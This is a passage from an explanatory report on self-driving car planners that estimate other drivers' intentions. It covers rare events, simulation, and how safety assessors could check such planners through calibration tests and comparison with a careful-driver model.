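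Rare situations are hard for both approaches because people seldom demonstrate them. Tomov and colleagues say this is why imitation struggles with aggressive cut-ins and jaywalkers. Bagnell adds that expert drivers may make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and a reward fitted to their driving would reflect those mistakes. An explicit reward can at least be applied to a new scene, as when Pei and colleagues' system stopped predicting that cars would enter a closed road. It will still fail if the features leave out something in the scene, such as a driver who hasn't noticed a merging car.

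Operators generate rare events in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) shows a simulation that begins with a real event and continues with artificial camera and lidar images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Simulation can supply thousands of such scenes, but the people in them have to behave realistically. Tomov and colleagues warn that a planner trained among drivers who always brake in time may not learn to avoid being hit from behind, while one trained among recorded cars that never react may become too cautious about it. A good model of how other drivers respond would therefore be useful in the simulator even if the car never estimated anyone's reward on the road.

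### What a safety assessor could check

With explicit reward estimates, an assessor could read the list of features and confirm, for instance, that every driver type has a penalty for collisions. After a crash, a log would show the probability the planner had assigned to each driver type. If the planner still gave "cautious" a probability of 0.95 after the driver at the merge had held position once, it must have started with a probability below 1% for "aggressive", and the assessor could ask what evidence justified that starting value. The assessor could also feed the planner deliberately wrong estimates and see whether the fixed safety limits still prevent a crash.

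No one can measure a driver's real reward weights independently, so an assessor can only test the predictions that follow from the inferred weights. The same test works for a learned model that outputs probabilities. If a planner predicts a 70% chance of yielding in each of 100 encounters, about 70 drivers should yield, give or take 5 by chance. If only 50 do, the planner overestimates how often drivers yield. The test should concentrate on encounters in which the car began to merge, since accurate predictions in ordinary traffic could hide errors in merges.

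When a learned model has no readable estimates, assessors have to rely more on its behaviour. They can examine the independent layer that checks trajectories, as well as crash rates over many miles. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) lists evidence that the company weighs before a new driverless milestone, including public-road, closed-course and simulated tests and checks of its safety-critical systems.

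An assessor could also compare the car with a model of a good human driver. Waymo (2026) has developed one called ReD, which simulates how a careful and competent person revises their beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about other people's intentions, and decides whether to brake or swerve. If the model avoids a collision that the car failed to avoid, the car's response was probably inadequate. The assessor does not need to know the other driver's weights, and the comparison works for any kind of planner, but the result depends on how well ReD represents a careful person.

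None of these companies' documents shows whether a current rule or standard covers estimates of other drivers' character. The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out what safety models should assume about other road users, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate. Such assumptions can limit the harm from misjudging a driver, but a car that meets the standard could still be wrong about which drivers will make room.
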